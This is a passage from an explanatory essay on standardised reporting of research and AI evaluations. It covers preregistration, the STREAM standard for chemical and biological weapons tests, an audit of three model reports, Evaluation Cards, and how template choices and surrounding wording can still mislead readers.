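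Somebody else can hold the data until the presenter has published the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes another safeguard, which is to commit to using a model that its developer has not yet released, so that nobody can have tested prompts on it beforehand. This would protect less well if a prompt that steers today's models also steers the next one.

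### Standard tables for AI evaluations

AI developers publish their safety tests in model reports, also known as system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria and a three-page template. Under it, a report should state the number of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score and how human experts performed. It should also say what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer preregistered this.

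*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025.

| Model report | Test | Applicable criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
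| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported test | 5 of 19 |

All three developers published their reports before the standard existed, so these scores don't measure compliance, and newer reports may do better. The assessors had helped write the standard, though they invited each company to dispute their judgements. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusions.

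Two of the omissions could have changed a reader's view of the risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required one correct answer per question. The test's creators later recommended a harder version that required every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement the easier format had hidden.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

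Reporting is also often incomplete outside weapons tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of those results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting for how the model generates answers. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

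Reuel and colleagues fill in their cards automatically from existing databases, because evaluators have seldom adopted forms they must complete by hand. This reduces the work but can't recover unpublished details. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise summary instead, which would suit an official better than 28 criteria.

Even a short compulsory table would help with the benchmark scores discussed earlier. It could list the number of tasks in the test, the number left out, the attempts allowed per task and how the answer was chosen. A reader could then see at once that one score covered 477 problems and another 500, or that a score of 83% came from five attempts.

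### The choices that remain

Whoever writes a template chooses its denominators. The maker of system A could design a form for comparing AI systems that requires incidents per task and omits hours of operation, and every completed form would favour system A. The drug template could report deaths per 1,000 people per year, which would shrink the reported benefit from 1 to about 0.2. Schwartz and Woloshin acknowledge that somebody must choose the trials and outcomes for each facts box, and they wrote a handbook to make these choices consistent. A template is safer if a regulator, or a group whose members have competing interests, writes it before anyone knows whose product it will favour.

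Strict plans can also discourage exploration. A trial might reveal an unexpected side effect, or so many people might drop out that the planned analysis no longer makes sense. Researchers should report the side effect or the changed analysis and label it as unplanned, but they may hesitate if editors treat every departure from the plan as misconduct. Detailed plans also take time, and researchers with few assistants have less of it. Brodeur and colleagues mention a suggestion by Banerjee and colleagues that researchers publish a short report of the planned results alongside a main paper that can depart from the plan.

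A presenter who can't change the table can still choose the words around it. The journal articles on Abilify described the drug as "well tolerated", although 25% of patients who took it developed akathisia, compared with 4% on a placebo. A company could print "Halves the risk of death" above a correctly completed template, and the relative figure would probably still sway some readers. A template could limit this by also fixing the first sentence, such as "Over five years, 2 in 1,000 people died without the drug and 1 in 1,000 died with it". It could also require that no other claim be more prominent than that sentence, as American rules do for adjusted profits.
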